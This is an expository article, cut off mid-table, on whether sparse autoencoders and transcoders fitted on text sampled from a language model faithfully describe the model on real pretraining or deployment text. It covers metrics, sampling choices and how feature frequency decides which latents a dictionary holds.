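# Whether sparse dictionaries and circuits fitted on a model's own text hold on real text

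## What is being fitted, on what text, and why it might not transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing the intermediate numbers it computes. One common tool for language models is the sparse dictionary, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each internal state of the model as a sum of a few parts from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope each part stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket. They obtain the list by fitting the dictionary to internal states recorded as the model processes text.

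Dictionaries are usually fitted on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, dictionaries fitted on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as dictionaries fitted on 500 million. But under a strict matching test, only 2% of the parts in the 5-million-token dictionaries had a counterpart in the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. A small amount of text is therefore enough for a decent approximation of the model, but not for claims about particular parts.

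The obvious corpus for fitting a dictionary is the model's training data, but many developers do not disclose it. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives Meta's LLaMA models as an example. A public web corpus can stand in, but outsiders cannot check how closely it matches. Text generated by the model should also resemble its training data, so researchers can sample a corpus from the model and fit the dictionary to that, as Cho and colleagues did. It is still an open question whether the parts found this way are the ones the model uses when it reads text it did not write.

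### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation for every token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small, several thousand in larger models). A single number in this vector often responds to several unrelated properties of the text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own dimension. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions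 that are not at right angles interfere with one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, which leaves plenty of room for extra features.

Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The case for using dictionaries has also weakened a little since then. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the individual neurons of a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) are as sparse a basis as a fitted dictionary.

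A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, one per latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction. Training minimises

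$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(penalty on active latents)}$$

where λ sets how much reconstruction to give up for sparsity. The basic design that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* penalises the sum of the latents' values. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for every latent and zeroes whatever falls below it.

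McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept the model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters because the problem with unsuitable fitting text is that latents fail to match features.

### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes a state of the model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to describe a computation instead. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, also through a few active latents. Training one takes a similar amount of text, up to billions of tokens according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

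Transcoders are useful for finding circuits, the subgraphs of a model that account for most of its behaviour on some task. Suppose latent *i* in one layer feeds latent *j* in a later one. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of *i* to *j* at a given token is a product of two factors:

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is how strongly latent *i* fires on input $x$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of latent *j*. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is the same for all prompts, which is an advantage over studying prompts one at a time. In the paper's example, an experiment on one prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames drives some later latent, but not whether English surnames would drive it too.

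The fixed factor is the same for all prompts once the transcoder exists, but the transcoder was fitted on a particular body of text. Dunefsky and colleagues say the method requires a transcoder that is sufficiently faithful to the block it replaces. If a transcoder imitates the block well on the fitting text but badly on other text, the fixed factor still gives a value on the other text, but that value describes the transcoder rather than the model.

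### Three measurements

Work on dictionaries relies on a few standard quantities. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

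Cross-entropy recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, defines it using the model's prediction loss under three conditions: with the model intact ($H_{orig}$), with the reconstruction in place ($H^*$), and with the activation set to zero ($H_0$).

$$\text{Cross-entropy recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{orig}}$$

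A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

All of these are averages over a dataset, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes explicit by writing the dataset into its formula for L0. The same dictionary therefore has different scores on different text. Here are invented numbers for an SAE fitted on a model's own samples:

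| | Held-out samples | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 64 |
| Squared error, variance | 10, 50 | 18, 60 |
| FVU | 10/50 = 0.20 | 18/60 = 0.30 |
| Loss intact, reconstructed, zeroed | 2.0, 2.2, 10.0 | 3.0, 3.5, 10.0 |
| Cross-entropy recovered | 7.8/8.0 = 97.5% | 6.5/7.0 = 92.9% |

The reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss on the samples and 0.5 on web text, two and a half times as much, yet cross-entropy recovered falls by less than five points. This metric divides by the increase in loss from deleting the activation outright, which is always large, so most dictionaries score well. It helps to report the raw increase in loss as well, as McDougall and colleagues do. A TopK SAE activates about K latents on any text, so a change in L0 can serve as a warning sign only for designs such as JumpReLU that let the count vary.

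A good score on the real corpus also does not establish that individual latents mean the same thing there as on the fitting text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose decoder directions could move only slightly from a random start closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy loss, and sometimes beat them, so a dictionary can score well even when its directions are close to random.

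### What a change of text can do

Three kinds of text matter here. Model-sampled text is what the model under study generates, with or without a prompt. Pretraining text is what it was trained on. Deployment text is what the model processes in use, including users' messages, documents and its own replies. The categories overlap, since much of any chat log is model-sampled. McDougall and colleagues, who had access to Google's data, fitted the dictionaries for their base models on text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution. For the chat models, they took user prompts from two public collections, had Gemma answer them, and continued training the base dictionaries on the results.

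Write P for the distribution of activations that the fitting text produces and Q for the distribution that the real corpus produces. Training searches for the dictionary θ with the lowest average loss under P:

$$R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell_\theta(x)]$$

This objective does not depend on Q, so training does little or nothing to make the dictionary fit activations that occur under Q but rarely or never under P.

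Fitting an SAE on more of the model's own text may not make it transfer better to real text. Ghosh and colleagues proved sufficient conditions for an SAE fitted on a random fraction of the data to end up, as the data grows, with the same latents as one fitted on all of it. One condition is that both runs share the same population objective, including the weight it gives to each kind of activation. Switching from real text to model samples breaks that condition. The latents could still agree, since the conditions aren't necessary, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

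Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why the best dictionary should depend on the corpus. An optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when some other latent is active. Every labrador is a dog, so separate latents for "labrador" and "dog" are unstable, and training pushes towards mutually exclusive ones, such as "labrador" and "dog of another kind". But something that appears only alongside another thing in one corpus can appear without it in another.

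Testing this condition takes little compute. Dorrell took an SAE for GPT-2 small that had been trained on OpenWebText, a web corpus, and checked about 14 million pairs of latents. No pair violated the condition on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. So a dictionary can meet the condition after a modest change of corpus and still fail it after a larger one. A base model's free-running samples are probably closer to its pretraining text than code is to web prose, though this is a guess. Even if a dictionary passed the test on those samples, it might not be optimal for them, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

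Some latents in a dictionary fitted on model-sampled text will also fire on the real corpus, with the same meaning in both. These shared latents are the ones the researcher hoped to find.

Other latents will be specific to the sampled text. If the model falls into repetitive loops when it generates freely, some latents may represent those loops. These latents use up dictionary capacity, and readers may mistake them for part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

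Some features of the real corpus may also have no latent at all. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, by Kissane and colleagues, reports a related case in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier research had identified a direction in activation space that governs whether a chat model refuses a request. SAEs fitted on web text could not rebuild that direction from a few interpretable latents, and the most refusal-related latent they contained was coarse and worked less well for steering the model. Because these SAEs were fitted on real text, the example illustrates the kind of failure but not how often fitting on a model's own samples causes it. A missing feature is the hardest outcome to notice because browsing the dictionary cannot reveal it. Finding it requires running the real text and checking what the reconstruction leaves out.

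In Dorrell's data, one latent fired on islands and beaches in OpenWebText and on nested indentation in code. Someone who counted only how often it fired would have classified it as shared.

### Features of the data or features of the model

A more basic doubt is that a dictionary may describe the text as much as the model. StefanHex, an interpretability researcher, raises it in a post asking whether SAEs find the model's own features. Training rewards an SAE for compressing activations into a short summary, and a good summary need not use the units that the model computes with. If a model was never trained on Wikipedia but its SAE was fitted on text that includes Wikipedia, StefanHex expects the SAE to produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, even though the model has no direction dedicated to that syntax.

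StefanHex objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the data. The objection does not cover features that the SAE misses because a concept is absent from the fitting text, since the model still has those features.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the argument more general. It distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In one example, a model receives two inputs and treats them as independent. If the two happen to fall on a curve throughout the data, a dictionary can find that curve in the activations even though the model doesn't use it. In another, a model represents colour and shape separately and sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with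 four latents will learn the four combinations, because each object then needs one active latent instead of two.

The fitting text can make this worse. If it contained only blue squares and red circles, two latents would describe everything in it, but a blue circle in the real corpus would only partly match each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that when two features always occur together in the activation data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

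In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text run through open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then tried to use it to pick out the tokens on which the latent fired. In many settings the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so its latents must have been explainable because of the text or the architecture.

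Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. So the trained models do contain something more abstract, but the usual scores don't reflect it.

A comment on the Apollo Research post replies to the doubt itself by pointing out that identical weights could be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another, so an analysis that ignores the data cannot provide safety-relevant meaning. StefanHex acknowledges a more modest view, that SAEs are a handy way to describe and steer activations, with no claim about the model's own units. Someone who holds that view has less reason to care where a latent comes from, but more reason to insist on deployment text, because the description has to be useful there. Bushnaq,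 in a post on the features a model thinks in, extends the doubt by questioning whether activations are a sum of the model's features at all. If they are not, no choice of fitting text will fix the problem.

Sampling from the model solves one part of this problem. A model that never saw Wikipedia is unlikely to write its citation syntax, so StefanHex's invented latent should not arise. Cho and colleagues make a similar case for sampling, arguing that text foreign to the model produces "fake features". The colour-and-shape problem remains, because it comes from the sparsity penalty. StefanHex says that even fitting on the model's exact training data would not be a full solution. The choice of corpus also doesn't determine a single dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose got different latents from identical text by changing only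 the random seed.

A model is given a lot of text that it would seldom generate, such as users' typing errors, badly scanned tables and fragments of languages it handles poorly. The features it uses to process such text will be rare in its own samples, so a dictionary fitted on those samples may have no latents for them.

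## Sampling text from the model and what the samples leave out

How rare such features become depends on how the researcher draws the samples. The researcher chooses the prompt, how to pick each token from the model's predictions, and how much text to generate.

### Where the text starts

The simplest method is to give a base model only its beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the marker that opens a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token, the sampler draws one, and the model then predicts the next token from what it has so far. A text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ comes out with probability

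$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid \text{BOS}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

which is the model's own estimate of how often such a document occurs. Cho and colleagues built all their datasets this way. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used the same method to retrain models on their own output, and they describe it in more detail. They let each sample run for up to 512 tokens and cut it at the first end-of-sequence token. They then joined the samples and split the result into blocks of 512 tokens.

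Unprompted text favours the subjects and formats a model produces most readily. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short neutral openings, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and collected 256,000 texts. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, compared with 23% for Qwen. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, although Kwon and Zou note that its scores on law benchmarks are not necessarily lower than other models'. So a model can have features for a subject that it almost never writes about unprompted. Training for maths and coding tasks probably explains some of the skew, so base models may be less skewed.

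The opening also changes the mix of topics. Expository openings such as "This article presents" produced more text about medicine and biology, while conversational ones produced more about mathematics and programming. Varying the openings therefore broadens the samples, but it also means that the researcher chooses part of the distribution.

A researcher can sample conversations from a chat model without any real prompts by giving it an empty chat template, which contains only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then generates both the user's message and the reply. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that post-training typically trains only the assistant's turns, so the generated user messages may not closely resemble what real users write.

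The template also makes the replies less varied. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, most replies in chat format described time as a river or a weaver. Without the template, the same models also described it as a mirror, an architect or a currency. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food", and for every request the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than its base model's.

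Rollouts from real user prompts, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma's chat models, avoid some of this. The prompts contain text that the model would seldom produce, and the replies are conditioned on it. But the replies are still in the model's own style, and conversations contain few of the ordinary web documents that make up much of the pretraining text.

### Temperature and truncation

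The sampler can also alter the model's predictions before drawing from them. Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each token $v$ to

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At $T=0.7$, a token that was 50 times less likely than the most likely token becomes 267 times less likely. Truncation, unlike temperature, makes some tokens impossible to sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach *p*, usually between 0.9 and 0.95.

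*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why people truncate. If 3% of the probability at each step belongs to implausible tokens, a 500-token text is almost certain to include at least one, since $1-0.97^{500}\approx 1$. The model then continues from the mistake, and the rest of the text can go wrong too.

Sampling without truncation still looks better for fitting a dictionary. Researchers can filter out derailed texts afterwards, but more sampling won't recover tokens that truncation excluded. Some generation software truncates by default, so Gupte and colleagues explicitly switched top-k off and set temperature and top-p to 1.0.

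Another drawback of low temperature is that the model can grow more confident as it writes. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text and tracked its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token. Entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, but at lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, because each predictable token made the model more confident about the next.

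### Length and number of texts

Long samples are more likely to collapse into repetition. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) reports that 84% of 1,000-token generations avoided collapse under standard sampling, but only 6% of 4,000-token generations did at a temperature of 1.0. Raising the temperature to 1.2 increased that to 55% but distorted the model's predictions. Kwon and Zou found repetitive loops in only 6.8% of outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Once a loop began, it nearly always ran until the token limit, so loops can make up a larger share of the tokens than of the texts. The two papers use different models and definitions, so researchers have to measure the rate for their own model.

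Short samples avoid most repetitive loops but leave out features that need a long context. Cho and colleagues fitted their dictionaries on sequences of 128 tokens for GPT-2 small, 512 for the LLaMA and Pythia models, and 1,024 for Gemma. A total of 100 million tokens gives about 780,000 separate texts at 128 tokens each, or about 98,000 at 1,024.

Joining samples and cutting them into equal blocks can also split a conversation. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* attributes part of the poor performance of SAEs on chat models to such cuts. Its training method had a mean squared error of 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against 1.51 and 5.20 for two baselines. But the method also addresses the choice of dataset, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the cuts.

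### What the FaithfulSAE datasets contain

Cho and colleagues published token statistics for eight sampled datasets. They used Pythia 6.9B only to generate text. For each of the other models, they fitted dictionaries on about 100 million tokens, or 150 million for LLaMA 3.1-8B.

| Model | Tokens (millions) | Vocabulary seen anywhere | Vocabulary seen in first position | First-token KL divergence |
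|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 110.7 | 99.80% | 21.49% | 0.26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 100.0 | 99.31% | 5.43% | 1.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 103.2 | 99.04% | 3.14% | 1.12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.6 | 99.41% | 13.38% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2B | 121.0 | 93.44% | 0.40% | 2.24 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 110.1 | 95.78% | 8.27% | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 110.4 | 96.09% | 9.18% | 0.19 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 180.3 | 98.04% | 10.31% | 0.11 |

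The samples' high coverage of the vocabulary is weak evidence that they capture the model's distribution, though Cho and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so in a dataset of 110.7 million each one could appear about 2,200 times, and it needs to appear only once to count. Features usually depend on context as well as on the current token. There are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of GPT-2 tokens, so this dataset can contain at most 4.4% of them. Most pairs never occur in real text either, so their absence isn't a flaw in the samples. But a dataset can contain every token and still lack most of the contexts in which a feature would appear.

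The first token matters more than other positions because all later tokens depend on it. Low coverage of the vocabulary at this position is not necessarily bad, since many tokens are word fragments that never open a document. A fair comparison would use the first tokens of an equal number of real documents.

The KL divergence between the first tokens in the dataset and the model's predictions after BOS is more worrying. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Cho and colleagues regard values below 2 as good, but faithful sampling on this scale should give values close to zero. At 1,024 tokens per text, Gemma 2B's dataset holds about 118,000 texts, which open with only about 1,000 different tokens. If those openings came from the model's own predictions, the tokens that never appeared would have a combined probability below 1% by the standard Good–Turing estimate, and the divergence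 would be tiny. Cho and colleagues attribute the missing first tokens to limited sampling, but that probably cannot explain a value of 2.24.

Truncation may partly explain the divergence. The instructions for Cho and colleagues' code include an example with a temperature of 1.0, and one example file name ends in "1.0_0.9", which could mean a top-p of 0.9. Keeping only the most probable 90% of a distribution produces a divergence of about −ln 0.9 = 0.105, which is also the smallest value in the table. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the larger values.

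Cho and colleagues suggest drawing the first token from a uniform distribution, or raising the temperature. Either would make the openings more varied, but it would also make the samples less like what the model would normally write, which is what they were meant to represent.

### How often a rare feature goes missing

Suppose a feature occurs at a rate *r* per token in the real corpus, the samples under-produce it by a factor *c*, and the researcher generates *N* tokens. If occurrences are independent, the expected number and the chance of seeing none are

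$$\lambda = \frac{N r}{c}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda}$$

A feature that fires once per 10 million tokens should fire 10 times in 100 million tokens of the real corpus, and the chance of missing it is about 0.005%. If the feature is ten times rarer in the model's samples, the expected number in 100 million sampled tokens falls to one, and the chance of missing it rises to $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Out of a thousand such features, about 370 would have no examples. Many of the others would have only one or two, which is probably too few for the dictionary to learn a latent for them.

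Assuming that a feature's activations are independent understates the chance of missing it, because activations cluster. A document about a rare disease may activate the relevant feature ten times. With bursts of ten, the 100 million real tokens contain one such document on average, so the chance of missing the feature is 37%. If such documents are ten times rarer in the model's samples, the chance rises to 90%.

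Generating a billion tokens would make up for a tenfold shortfall, but nothing makes up for a feature that truncation has ruled out.

### Evidence that sampling thins the tails

The tenfold figure is invented, but there is good evidence of some shortfall. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes a known tendency of language models to produce common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. Truncation is not the only cause. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports on models trained on artificial languages in which the true probability of every sequence was known. The models gave too little probability to real sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences. Untruncated samples from such a model would contain too few unusual but genuine texts and too many malformed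 ones.

*GRAFT* (2026) compared word frequencies in human text with those in 1,000 unprompted samples from each of several sizes of a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Common words appeared almost exactly as often as in human text, but rare words were missing, and the shortage in the rarest group was no smaller at 652 million parameters than at 105 million. The slope of log frequency against log rank was −1.227 for the samples and −0.986 for human text. By a rough calculation that assumes these slopes hold across the whole range, the 10,000th most common word would be about nine times rarer, relative to the most common word, than in human text. Models that write token by token may lose fewer rare words.

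Translation was largely unaffected, because the model could copy rare words from the source text. This supports using rollouts from real prompts, which also supply the model with rare words.

Research on model collapse studies models trained repeatedly on their own output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), each round starts from a slightly thinner tail than the last, and low temperature or tight truncation speeds up the loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews work that separates an early stage, in which rare events disappear, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and uniform. Fitting a dictionary to samples takes one round of generation and no retraining, so the late stage should not arise. The early losses can still occur, and turning off truncation does not prevent all of them. Gupte and colleagues' models got worse at predicting real text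 over five rounds even with untruncated samples.

### How a model processes its own text

Even samples that cover every topic might not be enough, because a chat model's activations can depend on whether it wrote the text. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. Those texts differ in format and content as well as authorship, so the researchers also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and read one another's replies. Every model was most confident on its own replies. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about 2 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap.

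The difference also appears inside the model. G. and Lindsey grouped activations at layer 21 by quantities such as how surprising the latest token was, then averaged each group to find the directions that track those quantities. The chat model's directions mostly resembled the base model's on web text, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one quantity, but on the chat model's own replies the similarities were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. When they kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced its replies with another model's, the directions from the two sets of replies were still nearly at right angles.

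A dictionary fitted on a chat model's rollouts could therefore learn directions for uncertainty and surprise that do not apply when the model reads a web page or a user's document. The experiment covers only uncertainty and surprise, and features for topics or grammar may well carry over. Base models did not treat their own text differently, which gives some reassurance about using their BOS samples.

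### Measuring which features are missing

Researchers can also measure the gaps with a dictionary that already exists. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define a score called Feature Activation Coverage. They run a reference corpus and a synthetic dataset through a model with an SAE attached, and count a latent as active in a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold. If $F_{ref}$ and $F_{syn}$ are the sets of task-relevant latents that ever activate in each dataset, then

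$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|F_{syn}|}{|F_{ref}|}, \qquad \text{missing}=F_{ref}\setminus F_{syn}$$

To improve post-training data, they then prompted a language model to write examples that activate the missing latents. Across datasets, coverage correlated with task performance at 0.95. With 2,000 targeted examples, they roughly matched the instruction-following results of 300,000 examples from MAGPIE, which samples conversations from an empty chat template. This suggests that many of the MAGPIE examples were redundant for that task, but it does not show how well either dataset would work for fitting a dictionary.

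The score needs two changes before it can be used on samples meant for a new dictionary. First, the SAE used to compute it must be fitted on real text, because one fitted on the samples may share their gaps. Second, comparing how often each latent fires in the samples and in real text would be more informative than checking whether it fires at all. A single activation is enough for a feature to count as covered, so a large dataset can score well even if many features appear a hundred times less often than in real text. Even a reference corpus too small to fit a dictionary on can reveal large gaps of this kind.

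### Checks before fitting

Several checks need no dictionary at all, only a reference corpus that resembles the text the conclusions are meant to cover.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a separate scoring model. Samples should match the reference text's perplexity, since a low value can be as bad a sign as a high one. In *Next-Concept Modeling* (2026), real web text had a perplexity of 14.15 and ordinary samples from a model trained on it had 35.45. Always choosing the most probable token gave 1.07, because the output was extremely repetitive. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that ungrammatical word lists and repeating loops can match or beat trained diffusion models on perplexity and on the entropy of word frequencies. *GRAFT*'s samples also looked normal on that entropy measure, even though they were missing rare words. Grouping words by their frequency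 in the reference corpus and comparing each group's share of each dataset would have exposed the problem.

Kwon and Zou flag a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least 10 characters repeats at least five times in a row and the repeated stretch makes up at least 5% of the output. The share of flagged texts ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. They cut each flagged text where the repetition begins and keep the coherent part before it.

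Measuring the mix of languages and domains requires a classifier, and the same one should label both the samples and the reference text. When Kwon and Zou had three language models label the same texts by subject, any two of them agreed only 72% to 75% of the time. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones, can summarise the difference between the two sets of labels. It needs a baseline because even two halves of one dataset differ a little. When Kwon and Zou split their prompts in half at random, the divergence averaged 0.06. A single number can also hide the loss of a small domain, so the individual shares are worth checking. If law makes up 2% of the reference and 0.2% of the samples, prompting the model with real legal text will fill the gap faster than generating ten times as much unprompted text.

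## How the fitting text decides which features a dictionary holds

A feature can occur thousands of times in the samples and still not get a latent. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, usually far fewer than there are features in the text, so training has to leave some out, and which ones depends largely on how common each feature is in the fitting text.

### Why common features get latents first

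Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as the problem of dividing *N* latents among the features. Suppose feature *i* occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on those tokens when the feature has $n_i$ latents. The best dictionary then minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

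In the simplest case, each feature is a single direction that is either absent or present with strength 1. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the reconstruction error if the dictionary has no latent for it. With a latent, the reconstruction is perfect and the only loss is the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for feature *i* therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature occurs, so the *N* latents go to the *N* most common features.

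Real features also differ in strength. If feature *i* has strength $a_i$, leaving it out costs $a_i^2$ per occurrence, and a latent for it lowers the loss by

$$p_i\,(a_i^2-\lambda)$$

A feature's priority for getting a latent is roughly its frequency times the error that the latent removes each time the feature occurs. Changing the text changes the frequencies, which can change the features' order of priority.

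This invented example is much simpler than any real dictionary, with four features and only three latents. The last two columns give the reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens.

| Feature | Error removed per occurrence | Per 1,000 tokens, corpus | Per 1,000 tokens, samples | Reduction, corpus | Reduction, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Medical terms | 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
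| Typing errors | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| Stock closing phrases | 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

The dictionary fitted on the real corpus has latents for brackets, medical terms and typing errors. The one fitted on samples has a latent for stock closing phrases instead of typing errors. If a researcher tests each dictionary on its own fitting text, the one fitted on samples looks better, because representing typing errors would reduce its loss by only 2, compared with 10 for the feature the other dictionary leaves out. On the real corpus, representing typing errors would reduce its loss by 16.

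Generating more text would not help. Typing errors would occur about 50,000 times in 100 million sampled tokens, which is plenty of examples, but the other three features would still be worth more. A wider dictionary would fix this, as would samples with more typing errors. This problem is separate from a feature having too few examples to learn from, and it can affect much more common features.

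The example assumes that every latent serves one feature and that the features are at right angles. Michaud and colleagues make the same assumptions and acknowledge that real SAEs violate them.

Their model also covers features that vary continuously instead of being on or off. When they fitted SAEs to points on a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of latents each covered a smaller arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. A common continuous feature can take latents away from rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because most of its latents went to the most common one. It is unclear whether this happens in real models.

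The risk depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. If the *i*-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and *n* latents reduce the common feature's loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, the problem appears when α exceeds β. If features followed the word-frequency slopes that *GRAFT* measured, α would be about 0.23 for the samples and about zero for human text, so the samples would be more prone to the problem. However, word frequencies are only a loose guide to feature frequencies.

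### How wide a dictionary has to be

Michaud and colleagues note that their model agrees with earlier findings on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where SAEs acquired latents for concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods roughly in order of frequency. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents, meaning those that ever fire. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. By the same rule, if a concept is ten times rarer in a model's samples than in the real corpus, the dictionary has to be about ten times as wide to include it.

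A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone browsing the dictionary would find no latent for New York City, and a circuit built from latents would represent the city with several of them.

The Claude results leave open whether a concept gets a latent because it is common in the fitting text or because it is common in the pretraining data. Those SAEs were fitted on text very similar to the model's pretraining data, so concepts common in one were common in the other. The model might represent a concept more strongly if it was common in pretraining, and that could give it a latent whatever text the SAE was fitted on. Separating the two explanations requires changing only the fitting text.

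### One chat model, two fitting texts

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs fitted on different text for the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Kissane and colleagues fitted one on 400 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection made up mostly of web text, and the other on 400 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same training settings. The researchers put both texts into Qwen's chat format, with each Pile document in place of a user's message. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text.

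| Fitted on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Cross-entropy recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
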